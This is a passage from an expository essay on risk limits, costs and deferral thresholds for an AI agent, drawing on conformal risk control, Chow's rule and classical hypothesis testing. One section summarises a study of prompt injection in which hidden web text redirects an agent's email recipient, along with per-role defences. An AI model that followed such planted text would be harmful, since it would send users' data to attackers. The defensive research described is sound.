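As in ordinary conformal risk control, the calculation assumes that the next case will bring the largest possible loss, but here it also multiplies that loss by 100. Suppose the errand agent could lose at most $10,000 on one action and made no errors in 2,000 calibration cases. The lowest CVaR the method could certify would be about $500. Certifying a CVaR of $50 would take about 20,000 cases without a loss, or about 500,000 if the agent could lose $250,000 on one action.

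As before, the method requires all orders of the cases to be equally likely. The designer must also choose t without looking at the calibration cases and know the largest possible loss. Yeh and colleagues let this maximum vary with the threshold, which helps if a stricter threshold also stops the agent from making large payments.

The CVaR result also lets the designer count the cost of questions. As the threshold loosens, a wrong action adds a loss while a correct one saves the cost of asking. Ordinary conformal risk control requires every loss to move in the same direction, but the CVaR version allows some to rise while others fall. It requires the worst loss at the strictest setting to be no larger than the CVaR limit. An agent that can always ask a question for $1 easily meets this condition. If the delay from asking could itself cause a disaster, there may be no setting safe enough to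 start from.

Without a known maximum loss, the main obstacle is getting enough data. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study estimates of CVaR from heavy-tailed losses. As data is added, their bound on the error shrinks more slowly for heavier tails, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in general. For the Pareto law with an index of 1.2, halving the bound takes more than 64 times as much data. At 1.05, it takes more than two million times as much. They also show that a single observation can change which option has the lower estimated CVaR, even when one option is clearly better. The designer's choice between two thresholds could therefore depend on whether the log happens to include one wiped database.

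Calibration also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*. Their controller adjusts the threshold after every case, tightening it when recent losses push the estimated CVaR above the limit and loosening it otherwise. A second calculation keeps updating the cut-off t. They prove that after T cases, the CVaR of the actual losses exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by √T. This holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, provided the losses stay between known bounds.

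The constant is large for rare losses. With the figures in the proof, the permitted excess at the 99% level stays above the largest possible loss until the agent has handled more than six million cases, so the guarantee rules out nothing before then. At the 90% level, the excess falls below the largest possible loss after one or two thousand cases. The controller may do much better in practice, and Chen and colleagues demonstrate it on investment portfolios and on toxic output from language models. It suits recurring losses that the owner can survive, but tightening the threshold after the first disaster doesn't help if that disaster has already destroyed the company.

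### What a clean record can prove

A long run without a catastrophe only puts an upper limit on the catastrophe rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n cases without a catastrophe, the owner can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

Showing that the errand agent's catastrophe rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a catastrophe, or more than eight years at 1,000 actions a day. One catastrophe along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million cases.

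The same bound shows how much evidence Chow's rule needs. After n cases without a catastrophe that costs C, the expected loss per action could still be as high as 3C/n. To show that this is less than the cost of a question, d, the owner needs more than 3C/d clean cases. If a question costs $1, that is 15,000 cases for a $5,000 contract and 750,000 for a $250,000 wallet. Ordinary use could supply 15,000 cases in about two weeks, so it is feasible to test for moderately bad errors.

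These figures are optimistic because they assume that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If 1,000 deletions all rely on the same backup, they provide little more evidence about a failed backup than one deletion does. An update to the model may also make the old record irrelevant.

Knowledge of how a disaster could happen can replace some of this data. Weitzman gave the example of large asteroids, whose orbits and past collisions are understood well enough to show that the risk is very small and almost known. He saw no comparable knowledge for extreme climate change. For the errand agent, checking that it has no permission to delete the database is better evidence of safety than several years without an accident.

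### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't learn about catastrophes, meaning irreparable harms, by causing them can still learn from a mentor who knows how to avoid them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of cases and may ask the mentor what to do in any of them. The agent never sees how risky its own actions were and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking about a smaller and smaller share of cases.

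They first show that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of cases will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible cases into many small regions. In each region, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and learning which action is safe in one region gives no information about the others.

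For example, suppose there are 10,000 regions and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million cases. It has to guess in at least 9,000 regions and is wrong in about half of those. Its average risk of catastrophe is then about one in 90,000 per case, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million cases is less than one in 10,000. An error rate that looks negligible for one case can therefore be intolerable over an agent's full deployment.

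Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of limited complexity. One version of this condition requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many cases its policies can label in every possible way, and also requires that the cases don't cluster too tightly. In addition, what the mentor does in one case must be nearly as safe in a similar one.

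Under these conditions, the algorithm mostly follows the policy that best fits the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor about a few random cases, and about any case too far from those in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm would otherwise take. As the number of cases grows, the share it asks about goes to zero, and so does the gap between the agent's total risk of catastrophe and the mentor's.

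This agent abstains when a case is unfamiliar, so the designer doesn't have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. But the agent may have to ask very often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on questions in a million cases is about 100,000 if one number describes each case, and about 720,000 if ten do. Real files and invoices need many more than ten, unless the agent has a very good way to judge which cases are alike.

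The 2024 result deals only with safety, which an agent could also achieve by choosing harmless but useless actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also have to get work done, in settings where an action can permanently close off later options. Under similar conditions, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's goes to zero, and the agent again asks for help in a shrinking share of cases. A catastrophe that ruins all later work would lose the agent a large part of the total reward, so the agent can't close the gap without making such catastrophes rare. The guarantee still weakens very quickly as the number of features that describe a case grows.

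Both results compare the agent with its mentor, so an owner who approves deletions without reading them would teach the agent to be just as careless. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to use AI for them.

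## The case for capping severe errors and pricing the rest

The owner of the errand agent can estimate the loss from most of its mistakes, because they have restored many drafts and know how long it takes. They have no such experience with a wiped database, but they are sure it must almost never happen. Under the mixed position, the designer sorts errors by severity, sets a fixed limit on the severe ones, and minimizes the total loss from other errors and from the agent's questions within that limit.

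Capping severe errors and pricing the rest avoids a weakness of each main rule. Chow's rule makes the threshold depend on an average loss, which one unseen loss could multiply, and an error-rate target counts a wiped database the same as a typo. People who can't agree on what a customer database is worth may still agree that an agent should lose one at most once in many years.

### A limit that works as a surcharge

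Let r(x) be the chance that acting on case x is an error of any kind, and s(x) the chance that it is a severe one. The designer chooses the cases on which the agent acts so as to

minimise e × (expected errors) + d × (deferrals), subject to expected severe errors ≤ L.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove what the best rule looks like for a broad class of problems like this. It scores each option by its ordinary value, subtracts a fixed multiple of the amount it uses up of each limit, and picks the option with the highest score. For the errand agent, this means acting when

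e × r(x) + λ × s(x) < d.

A severe error therefore counts as e + λ instead of e. The added penalty, λ, is the same for every case, and the limit L determines its size. The designer raises λ from zero until the expected number of severe errors falls to L. If the agent already meets the limit when λ is zero, the rule is Chow's.

On day one, with a loss of 20 units for an error and 1 for a question, Chow's rule accepts 850 actions. Suppose they carry the following risks.

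| Action | Number | Chance of any error | Chance of a severe error | Expected severe errors | Surcharge at which asking costs no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting drafts | 600 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.006 | 90,000 |
| Tidying shared files | 200 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.020 | 6,000 |
| Paying invoices | 50 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.050 | 600 |

The total is 0.076 severe errors a day, or about one every 13 days. If the owner will accept only one every 20 days, L is 0.05. Asking about some of the invoices meets this limit with the smallest increase in expected loss, so the surcharge is 600 units. The agent pays 24 invoices by itself and asks about the other 26, which adds 15.6 units to the day's expected loss. If the owner will accept only one severe error every 50 days, the agent has to ask about every invoice and 60 of the shared files, and the surcharge rises to 6,000 units.

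The 50 invoices are equally risky, so the agent can pick the 24 at random. Charusaie and Samadi show that allowing random choices also makes the problem much easier to solve. A designer who has one limit then needs to find only the surcharge and the share of borderline cases to accept. If the rule can't use randomness, finding the best one under a cap on deferrals can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit.

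### Why severe errors need their own limit

A limit on the overall error rate does little to control a rare kind of error. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in agents that read text planted by an attacker. When an agent sends an email, a web page it has read may properly influence the body. But if hidden text on the page changes the recipient, the email goes to the attacker. The paper therefore sorts the fields of each tool call by role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content.

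If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall error limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p within that role. Targets made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so an overall limit of 1% would allow up to about 8% of targets to be wrong.

The method gives each role its own limit and uses conformal risk control to set a threshold for that role. Each field gets a score that rises with its similarity to untrusted text and falls with its similarity to the user's request. If the score is above the threshold, the software restores a trusted value if it has one. Otherwise, it abstains or asks.

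Rahman and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current. In one test with an overall 10% limit, only 2.9% of all fields were wrong, yet every target the attacker had changed was accepted. With a separate 2% limit for targets, at most 0.3% of targets were wrong for any model.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found the same effect without an attacker. They tested seven kinds of classifier on 15 datasets, including card fraud, hospital readmissions and truck failures, in 3,150 runs. With one 90% target for all cases, the prediction sets contained the true label for an average of only 30.5% of rare-class cases. For truck failures, the figure was 0.8% with some classifiers. Separate 90% targets for each class raised the average to 92.2% and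 the truck-failure figure to 89.8%.

### The cost of separate limits

*Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) studies how few cases a classifier can defer while meeting a separate error limit for each of two classes. Its method learns one acceptance rule per class and abstains when both rules accept the same case. Each rule may reject at most a fixed share of its own class. The paper sets both limits at 5% and compares this method with Lei's (2014), which uses estimated class probabilities.

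| Dataset | Deferred by Lei's method | Deferred by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal disorders | 35% | 26% |
| Telescope signals | 60% | 43% |
| Brain signals from one person | 23% | 0.8% |
| Vowel sounds | 56% | 45% |
| Motor faults | 28% | 1.7% |
| Simulated data | 60% | 44% |

The new method's average error rates for each class were between 4.2% and 5.5%, so it met the limits only approximately. It still deferred more than 40% of cases on three of the six datasets. The method doesn't include any costs, so an owner can't use it to judge whether that many deferrals are justified.

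Rahman and colleagues' limits also made agents less useful. Without a defence, the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks and 39.7% of attacks succeeded. With separate limits, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the software rejected suspicious calls and 25.2% when it restored trusted values. The software also changed or blocked 30.6% of legitimate fields. A live agent might do better, since the recorded agents couldn't try another approach after a rejection.

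Singh and colleagues include the cost of human review. Their system defers every case whose prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label. Review saves money if it costs less than a break-even price, which is the reduction in average error cost divided by the share of cases deferred. If deferring 40% of cases reduces the average error cost by 0.2 units, each review can cost up to 0.5 units. In their tests, the break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 units as the cost of missing a positive case rose from 5 to 50. The savings disappeared if reviewers were wrong about 18% of the time or more.

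With a false alarm priced at 1 unit, a miss at 10 and a review at 0.5, the paper reports an average cost of 0.313 per case for conformal sets. That is 39% less than the 0.510 it reports for a cost-based threshold that never defers. But the paper's summary table puts the cost of that threshold at 0.340, which would reduce the saving to about 8%. The paper also didn't test Chow's rule, which at these prices would defer every case with a 5% to 50% chance of being positive, so the benchmark can't show that conformal sets are a cheaper way to choose cases for review than Chow's rule.

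### What people still have to supply

| Study | Values people supply | What the method finds from data |
|---|---|---|
| Kalan and colleagues | An error limit for each class | Two acceptance rules |
| Rahman and colleagues | The role of each field and a limit for each role | A threshold for each role |
| Singh and colleagues | Costs of a false alarm, a miss and a review, and a 10% limit for each class | A threshold for each class |

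None of these methods solves the whole constrained problem. The first two limit errors without pricing anything. Singh and colleagues use their costs to judge whether review was worthwhile, but they select cases for review using the limits alone. To use the full mixed rule, an owner would have to supply the severity classes, a limit for severe errors, and prices for ordinary errors and questions.

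### Recognising severity in time

The surcharge works only if the agent recognises before acting that an action could do severe harm. On the high-stakes tasks in Liu and colleagues' paired tests, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 53.3% of pairs. Models were also no more cautious when a task would change something. A judge model counted 63% of responses to such tasks as refusals, compared with 62% for tasks that only asked for information. When the danger became visible only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign.

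An action with the wrong label escapes the surcharge. Suppose the errand agent mistakes 10 of the 50 invoices for shared files. It pays all 10 without asking, and the expected number of severe errors rises to about 0.059 a day, while the agent's own calculation still gives 0.05. When Rahman and colleagues tested their method with 10% of the role labels wrong, 1.9% of targets were wrong and got through. With 30% of the labels wrong, the figure was 4.5%.

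### Too few severe cases

Splitting errors into classes also splits the calibration data. Conformal risk control can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 2,000 cases, that is 0.05%. If only 40 of them belong to the severe class, the lowest possible limit for that class is 2.4%, which is far too high for an error like wiping a database.

Rahman and colleagues had too few credential fields to certify a 1% limit on the error rate. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 300 calibration fields, but they had at most 22 for any model and sometimes none. Combining credentials with targets and commands gave them enough data, but the guarantee then applies only to the combined group, and the error rate for credentials alone could be much higher. Kalan and colleagues' guarantees are also weakest for the rarest class, because a class with fewer examples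 may exceed its limit by more.

Pricing severe errors instead of capping them doesn't remove the shortage of data on them. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) assigned costs of 1, 5 and 25 to leaving the path, a near miss and a collision. The main simulation ran for 2,000 episodes without a collision, so it provided no data on the error with the highest cost. Ferzana had to simulate another 600 episodes, 108 of which ended in a collision. The errand agent's owner could run similar simulations on a copy of the company's files.

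### Disagreement about the boundary

Capping severe errors removes the need to agree on a price for them, but people still have to agree on which errors are severe. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how well someone could reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the draft on only 75. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were higher than the draft and 6 were lower. Some of the differences were about whether outsiders might have seen a change, or who could reverse it.

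They also compared the draft with labels based on the tools' own descriptions. For 61 of 481 tools, whether the agent needed approval depended on which set of labels was used. Even a correct label may not apply everywhere. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades agents' actions by severity, points out that adding text to a file is reversible on a drive that keeps old versions but not on one that doesn't.

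An action can also be irreversible without being severe, such as sending a thank-you note. A reversible error may still do serious damage before someone corrects it. If a trading platform and its customer disagree about the cost of a bad trade, they may well disagree about whether it is severe.

Still, a boundary can be easier to settle than a price, because people can test many of the claims behind it, such as whether an action is reversible. No similar test can settle how much a customer's lost data is worth. For example, Waghmare and Sufi had labelled saving a change in Git, a version-control program, as fully reversible, but their experiments showed that the documented undo command didn't restore everything if the user was in the middle of merging two versions.

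### Irreversible by default

A cautious default can cover tools that nobody has labelled. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any call it doesn't recognise in the most severe class and asks a person before any action in the top three classes. An unrecognised tool then leads to an unnecessary question instead of an unexpected loss. The owner can move some actions to a lower class by making them reversible, for example by having the software copy a private file before each edit.

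The researchers applied this policy to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Under a simpler rule of asking before every change, it would have asked 1,895 times, so the five classes didn't reduce the number of questions. They did help with attacks, since the agent would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to one action, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

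Refusing irreversible actions outright can make an agent much less useful than asking about them would. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested software that blocks a change unless it can find a good enough way to undo it from a hand-written list of reversals. They tried it with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks with the software, but Qwen3.5-27B's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores don't measure how much harm the software prevented, so some of the lost performance may have come with extra safety.

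If the owner treats every irreversible action as severe, the errand agent could end up asking before each of the 50 payments. The owner could avoid many of these questions by also considering the amount, so that a mistaken $10 payment counts as an ordinary error even if nobody can get the money back.

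## How far the cost rule and the error-rate rule really differ

When the owner of the errand agent capped severe errors at one every 20 days, the cap had the same effect as adding 600 units to the penalty for each severe error. A designer can convert a target error rate into a penalty in much the same way. If every target corresponds to some penalty, Chow's rule and the error-rate rule may lead to the same behaviour.

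### One form of solution

*On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) proved that when the risks are known, the two rules have solutions of the same form. Franc and colleagues later added a third problem, bounded abstention, which caps the abstention rate instead of the error rate. In all three problems, the agent first picks the action with the lowest expected loss. It then acts if the conditional risk is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. At exactly the threshold, it acts with a fixed probability.

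An example shows why a threshold is best. Suppose an agent deletes a file with a 10% risk of error and asks about one with a 2% risk. If it swapped the two decisions, it would ask just as many questions and expect fewer errors. The best solution to any of the designer's three problems therefore can't contain such a pair. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) starts from a similar comparison and proves that a threshold is best for two labels and any distribution of cases.

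| Problem | The designer fixes | Threshold on conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based (Chow's rule) | The costs e and d | d/e, whatever the mix of cases |
| Bounded improvement (the error-rate rule) | The target error rate α | Depends on α and the mix of cases |
| Bounded abstention | The lowest acceptable coverage | Depends on the coverage and the mix of cases |

The table also shows that the designer can work out the threshold for Chow's rule before seeing any cases, but the other two rules require knowing how many cases there are at each level of risk.

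### From a target to a price

A Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a limit into a price, gives the threshold for the error-rate rule. Let c(x) be 1 if the agent acts on case x and 0 if it defers. The agent should take as many actions as possible while keeping expected errors at or below α times the number of actions. Franc and Prusa rearrange this limit as

sum of c(x) × (r(x) − α) ≤ 0.

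Each action now counts by how far its risk is above or below the target. If μ is the penalty for each unit of this sum, the agent maximises

sum of c(x) × [1 − μ × (r(x) − α)].

For a given μ, the best choice in one case doesn't depend on any other case. The agent should act whenever the expression in square brackets is positive, which means when

r(x) < α + 1/μ.

The designer adjusts μ until the agent just meets the limit. Chow's rule has the agent act when r(x) < d/e, so the two rules give the same decisions (apart from ties) when e/d equals 1/(α + 1/μ). This ratio, the implied price, is how many times worse than an abstention an error would have to be for Chow's rule to give the threshold the agent uses.

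On day one, the agent's 850 safest actions have 8 expected errors. A 1% target allows 8.5, which leaves room for 0.5 more. Each action at 10% risk adds 0.1 expected errors but also raises the number allowed by 0.01, so it uses up 0.09 of that room. The agent can therefore take about 5.6 of the 100 actions at this risk, which it does by taking each with a probability of 5.6%. On average, it takes 855.6 actions and makes 8.56 errors, an error rate of 1%.

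With a target of at most 1% errors, the riskiest actions the agent takes have a 10% chance of error. It could avoid one more error by asking ten more questions, but it doesn't ask them, so the target implies that one error counts as much as 10 deferrals. A reader might expect 100 from the 1% target, but 1% is an average, and 600 of the agent's actions have a much lower chance of error.

The implied price can never be higher than 1/α, because the threshold is α plus something positive. The price may also be a range instead of a single number. If the target were 8/850, or about 0.94%, the agent would take only the 850 safest actions. Any threshold between 2% and 10% gives that result, so the implied price could be anything from 10 to 50.

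Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, prove a general version of the argument for any number of limits, provided some rule stays strictly within all of them. They limit errors as a share of all cases, which is the wrong-action rate. The multiplier then equals the implied price, because taking another action doesn't raise the number of errors allowed. With a 1% limit on the wrong-action rate, the errand agent would take 20 of the actions at 10% risk instead of 5.6, but the implied price would still be 10.

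### Reading the price off a curve

Chow worked out in 1970 that the implied price is also the steepness of the curve that plots errors against deferrals, both as shares of all cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies the reject option to quantum measurements, explains that the steepness at any point equals the rejection threshold. On day one, cutting deferrals from 150 to 50 adds 10 expected errors, so the curve's steepness there is 10%.

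The solution to each of the three problems is a point on the same curve, which plots the wrong-action rate against the deferral rate. Setting a cost for deferral fixes the curve's slope at that point, capping deferrals fixes the point's horizontal position, and limiting the wrong-action rate fixes its height. With a selective-risk target, the point is where the curve meets a straight line that starts where the agent defers everything and whose slope is set by the target.

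An owner who sets the threshold by the cost rule can also use Chow's results to work out the error rate in advance. The lowest expected loss at a given threshold, counted in errors per case, is the area under a graph of the deferral rate against the threshold, from zero up to that threshold. On day one, the agent defers every action at thresholds below 0.5%, 40% of actions at thresholds from 0.5% to 2%, and 15% from 2% to 10%. The area up to a threshold of 5% is therefore 0.5% × 1 + 1.5% × 0.4 + 3% × 0.15, or 1.55%. Subtracting the loss from deferrals, 5% × 15%, leaves an error rate of 0.8%, which matches the 8 errors in 1,000 actions. The calculation requires calibrated probabilities but no labelled cases.

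When an agent is first deployed, the choice between the cost rule and the error-rate rule is mostly a matter of convenience. An agent with a 1% error-rate target and an agent with a cost of 10 would produce identical logs if they took the same share of borderline actions.

### Day two

Suppose the next day's work is easier. The agent again proposes 1,000 actions, but now 900 have a 0.5% chance of error, 50 have 2%, 30 have 10% and 20 have 40%. Errors and questions cost the owner the same as before.

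| Rule | Day | Deferrals | Expected errors | Selective risk | Threshold | Price of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate rule, α = 1% | One | 144.4 | 8.6 | 1% | 10% | 10 (implied) |
| Error-rate rule, α = 1% | Two | 16.7 | 9.8 | 1% | 40% | 2.5 (implied) |
| Chow's rule | One | 150 | 8 | 0.94% | 5% | 20 (stated) |
| Chow's rule | Two | 50 | 5.5 | 0.58% | 5% | 20 (stated) |

With the 1% target, the 900 safest actions leave room for 4.5 extra errors. The 2% group uses 0.5 of that and the 10% group uses 2.7. The remaining 1.3 is enough for about 3.3 of the actions with a 40% chance of being wrong, which use 0.39 each. The agent therefore goes ahead with one in six of these actions, although it would have asked about all of them the day before.

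An owner who thinks an error is as bad as 20 deferrals would not want this. With errors weighted that way, the error-rate rule loses about 213 units on day two, while Chow's rule loses 160. The gap is much smaller on day one, when the error-rate rule loses 316 and Chow's rule loses 310. Adjusting the target once wouldn't solve the problem. For the target to imply that an error is as bad as 10 deferrals, it has to be between 0.94% and 1.89% on day one and between 0.58% and 0.87% on day two, and these ranges don't overlap.

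A vendor could exploit the same arithmetic. For every 78 extra actions at 0.5% risk, the agent can take one more at 40%. The vendor could split simple jobs into more steps and count each as an action, either to make the agent look safer or to let it take more risks at the same reported error rate.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a similar effect in courts that decide which defendants to detain before trial. The false positive rate is the share of defendants detained among those who would not have reoffended. Suppose prosecutors start charging people with minor drug offences, and courts release them because they are unlikely to commit violent crimes. The false positive rate falls even though the courts detain the same people as before.

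A cap on deferrals moves the implied price in the opposite direction from an error target, so the agent becomes more cautious on the easier second day instead of bolder. If the owner can answer only 100 questions a day, the agent defers half of the 10% group on day one, at an implied price of 10. On day two, it can defer everything at 2% or more, so the implied price is between 50 and 200.

Chow's rule can let the error rate rise sharply from one day to the next. Suppose each of one day's 1,000 actions has a 4% chance of error, and an error counts as much as 20 questions. The agent acts on all of them and makes about 40 errors, because 40 errors count as 800 units and 1,000 questions would count as 1,000. This follows from the weight given to errors, but the error rate is more than four times that of day one. The owner can rely only on the expected error rate staying below 5%, because the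 agent acts only when the chance of error is below that threshold.

### Ten fewer questions

The argument against a separate target for each day doesn't depend on how many deferrals an avoided error is worth. Over the two days, the agent with the 1% target defers about 161 actions and makes about 18.4 errors. If it used one threshold of 10% on both days and deferred a suitable share of the borderline actions, it could make the same number of errors with about 151 deferrals.

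The agent can save questions by changing which actions it asks about. If it asks about the 3.3 actions with a 40% chance of error that it took on day two, it avoids 1.33 expected errors. It can then take another 13.3 actions with a 10% chance of error on day one without increasing the expected total. This adds 3.3 questions and removes 13.3, a net saving of 10. Any owner should prefer the result, whether an error is as bad as 2 questions or 200, as long as errors and questions are each equally bad on both days.

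Ten questions out of 161 is a modest saving. The loss is larger when the groups differ more, and it can affect people more seriously than a few extra interruptions. In an example from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, courts detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of committing a violent crime, so society accepts detaining four people to prevent one crime. To equalise false positive rates between black and white defendants at the smallest loss, the courts would need thresholds of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. At the margin, they would then detain about six people per crime prevented in the first group and about three in the second. According to the paper, equal error rates typically leave all groups worse off when risks are distributed differently, however society weighs crime against detention.

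### When the promise is about the rate

Chow's rule fixes how many extra abstentions are worth making to avoid one error, and its error rate varies with the work. The error-rate rule keeps the error rate fixed by letting that trade-off vary. Supporters of error-rate targets can accept this arithmetic and reply that the rate is what they promised. Suppose a firm uses the agent to pay its clients' invoices and tells them that at most 1% of the payments it makes will be wrong. Clients can use that figure to decide how much to set aside for mistakes. If 4% of a day's payments were wrong, learning that the firm had applied the same trade-off as always would hardly reassure them.

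*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, adds that even if a designer tunes the costs until the observed error rate matches a limit, the true rate may still be higher. Recent work on language models often starts from a promised error rate rather than from costs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for example, the user specifies the error rate.

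How well this reply works depends on the period the promise covers. If the firm promises 1% over both days together, the agent can take the 1,800 safest actions and 50 of the 130 with a 10% chance of error, which gives 150 deferrals and 18.5 errors. The implied price is then 10 on both days. If the designer can predict the mix of cases well enough to find the right price, the best way to keep a promise over a long period is therefore to apply that price throughout, as Chow's rule does. The agent asks extra questions in the two-day example because it has to meet the 1% target every day.

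Some clients have good reason to insist, because a good yearly average doesn't help a client who uses the firm only on its worst days or whose invoices are all hard to read. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this problem with three small language models, multiple-choice questions and an error limit of 10%. When the mix of questions shifted after calibration, using a single threshold led to error rates above the limit within groups in up to 47% of trials.

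Their method sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as those of similar difficulty, and falls back on a broader group when a narrow one has too little evidence. If every group meets the limit, any mix of those groups meets it too. On ARC Challenge, one of the two benchmarks, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the other benchmark, MMLU-Pro, one of those two models abstained on everything and the other, Llama-3.1-8B, still had some excess error.

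An error-rate target that has to hold within smaller and smaller groups eventually becomes equivalent to Chow's rule. Suppose the errand agent has to keep to 1% within each of its four risk groups. It can't take any action with a risk of 2% or more, because the same group has no safer actions to bring the average down. It therefore defers 400 actions on day one and 100 on day two, as it would under Chow's rule at a price of 100. A 1% target implies a price of 100 if it has to hold for every kind of case, but the agent then asks 500 questions over the two days instead of 161.

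## The older dispute between Neyman–Pearson testing and Bayesian decision theory

Statisticians began arguing about fixed error rates and stated losses in the 1930s, a generation before Chow. Their subject was hypothesis tests, which are rules for choosing between two explanations of the same data. For the errand agent, the explanations might be that a file is a signed contract or that it is an old draft.

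### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson doubted that probability theory alone could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run.

Suppose the agent tests the hypothesis that a file is a contract and deletes the file if it rejects the hypothesis. Deleting a contract is then a type I error, and keeping a draft is a type II error. α is a limit on the share of contracts that the agent deletes, and β is the share of drafts that it keeps.

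Neyman and Pearson did not say how large α should be. They compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They argued that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control both risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

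Their lemma gives the test with the lowest β for a given α. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the file is a draft divided by its probability if the file is a contract. Suppose the agent sees one of four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Share of contracts | Share of drafts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned, "draft" in the name | 1% | 50% | 50 |
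| Unsigned, old date | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Unsigned, no date | 20% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Signature page | 75% | 4% | 0.05 |

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the agent should delete files in order of likelihood ratio, starting with the highest, until its false-positive rate reaches α. If α is 5%, it deletes the first two kinds of file, which removes 80% of the drafts.

No other test that deletes the same share of contracts does better than the lemma's test. Apart from the evidence on which both tests delete, the two delete equal shares of contracts, but the lemma's test does so where the likelihood ratio is above the cut-off and the other test where it is below. The lemma's test therefore deletes more drafts.

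The best test can miss a real difference noticeably less often than a reasonable-looking one. Neyman and Pearson used five measurements with a known mean to test, at an α of 1%, whether the standard deviation was larger than supposed. When it was twice the supposed value, the best test missed this 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which doesn't use the known mean, missed it 49% of the time.

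### Wald adds losses

Abraham Wald treated testing as a decision with losses. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, his 1939 paper put testing and estimation in a single framework, in which each possible mistake has a weight and each procedure has a risk, its expected loss. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of a buyer who has to accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after inspecting a sample. The better decision depends on the unknown share of defective items.

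A Bayesian also assigns a prior probability to each hypothesis, before seeing the evidence. For the errand agent, this could be the share of contracts among the files. The agent minimises its expected loss by deleting a file when

likelihood ratio > (share of contracts × loss from deleting a contract) / (share of drafts × loss from keeping a draft).

Suppose deleting a contract loses $20, keeping a draft loses $2, and half the files are contracts. The cut-off is 10, so the agent deletes only the files with "draft" in the name. If there are four drafts for every contract, the cut-off falls to 2.5 and the agent also deletes the old unsigned files, as it does when α is 5%.

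Both schools therefore rank the evidence the same way. Neyman and Pearson's cut-off depends on α and on how the evidence varies among contracts, while the Bayesian cut-off depends on the prior odds and the losses. For any single test, a designer can find prior odds and losses that give the same cut-off as α. The schools disagree about what happens over several tests.

### One α for every test

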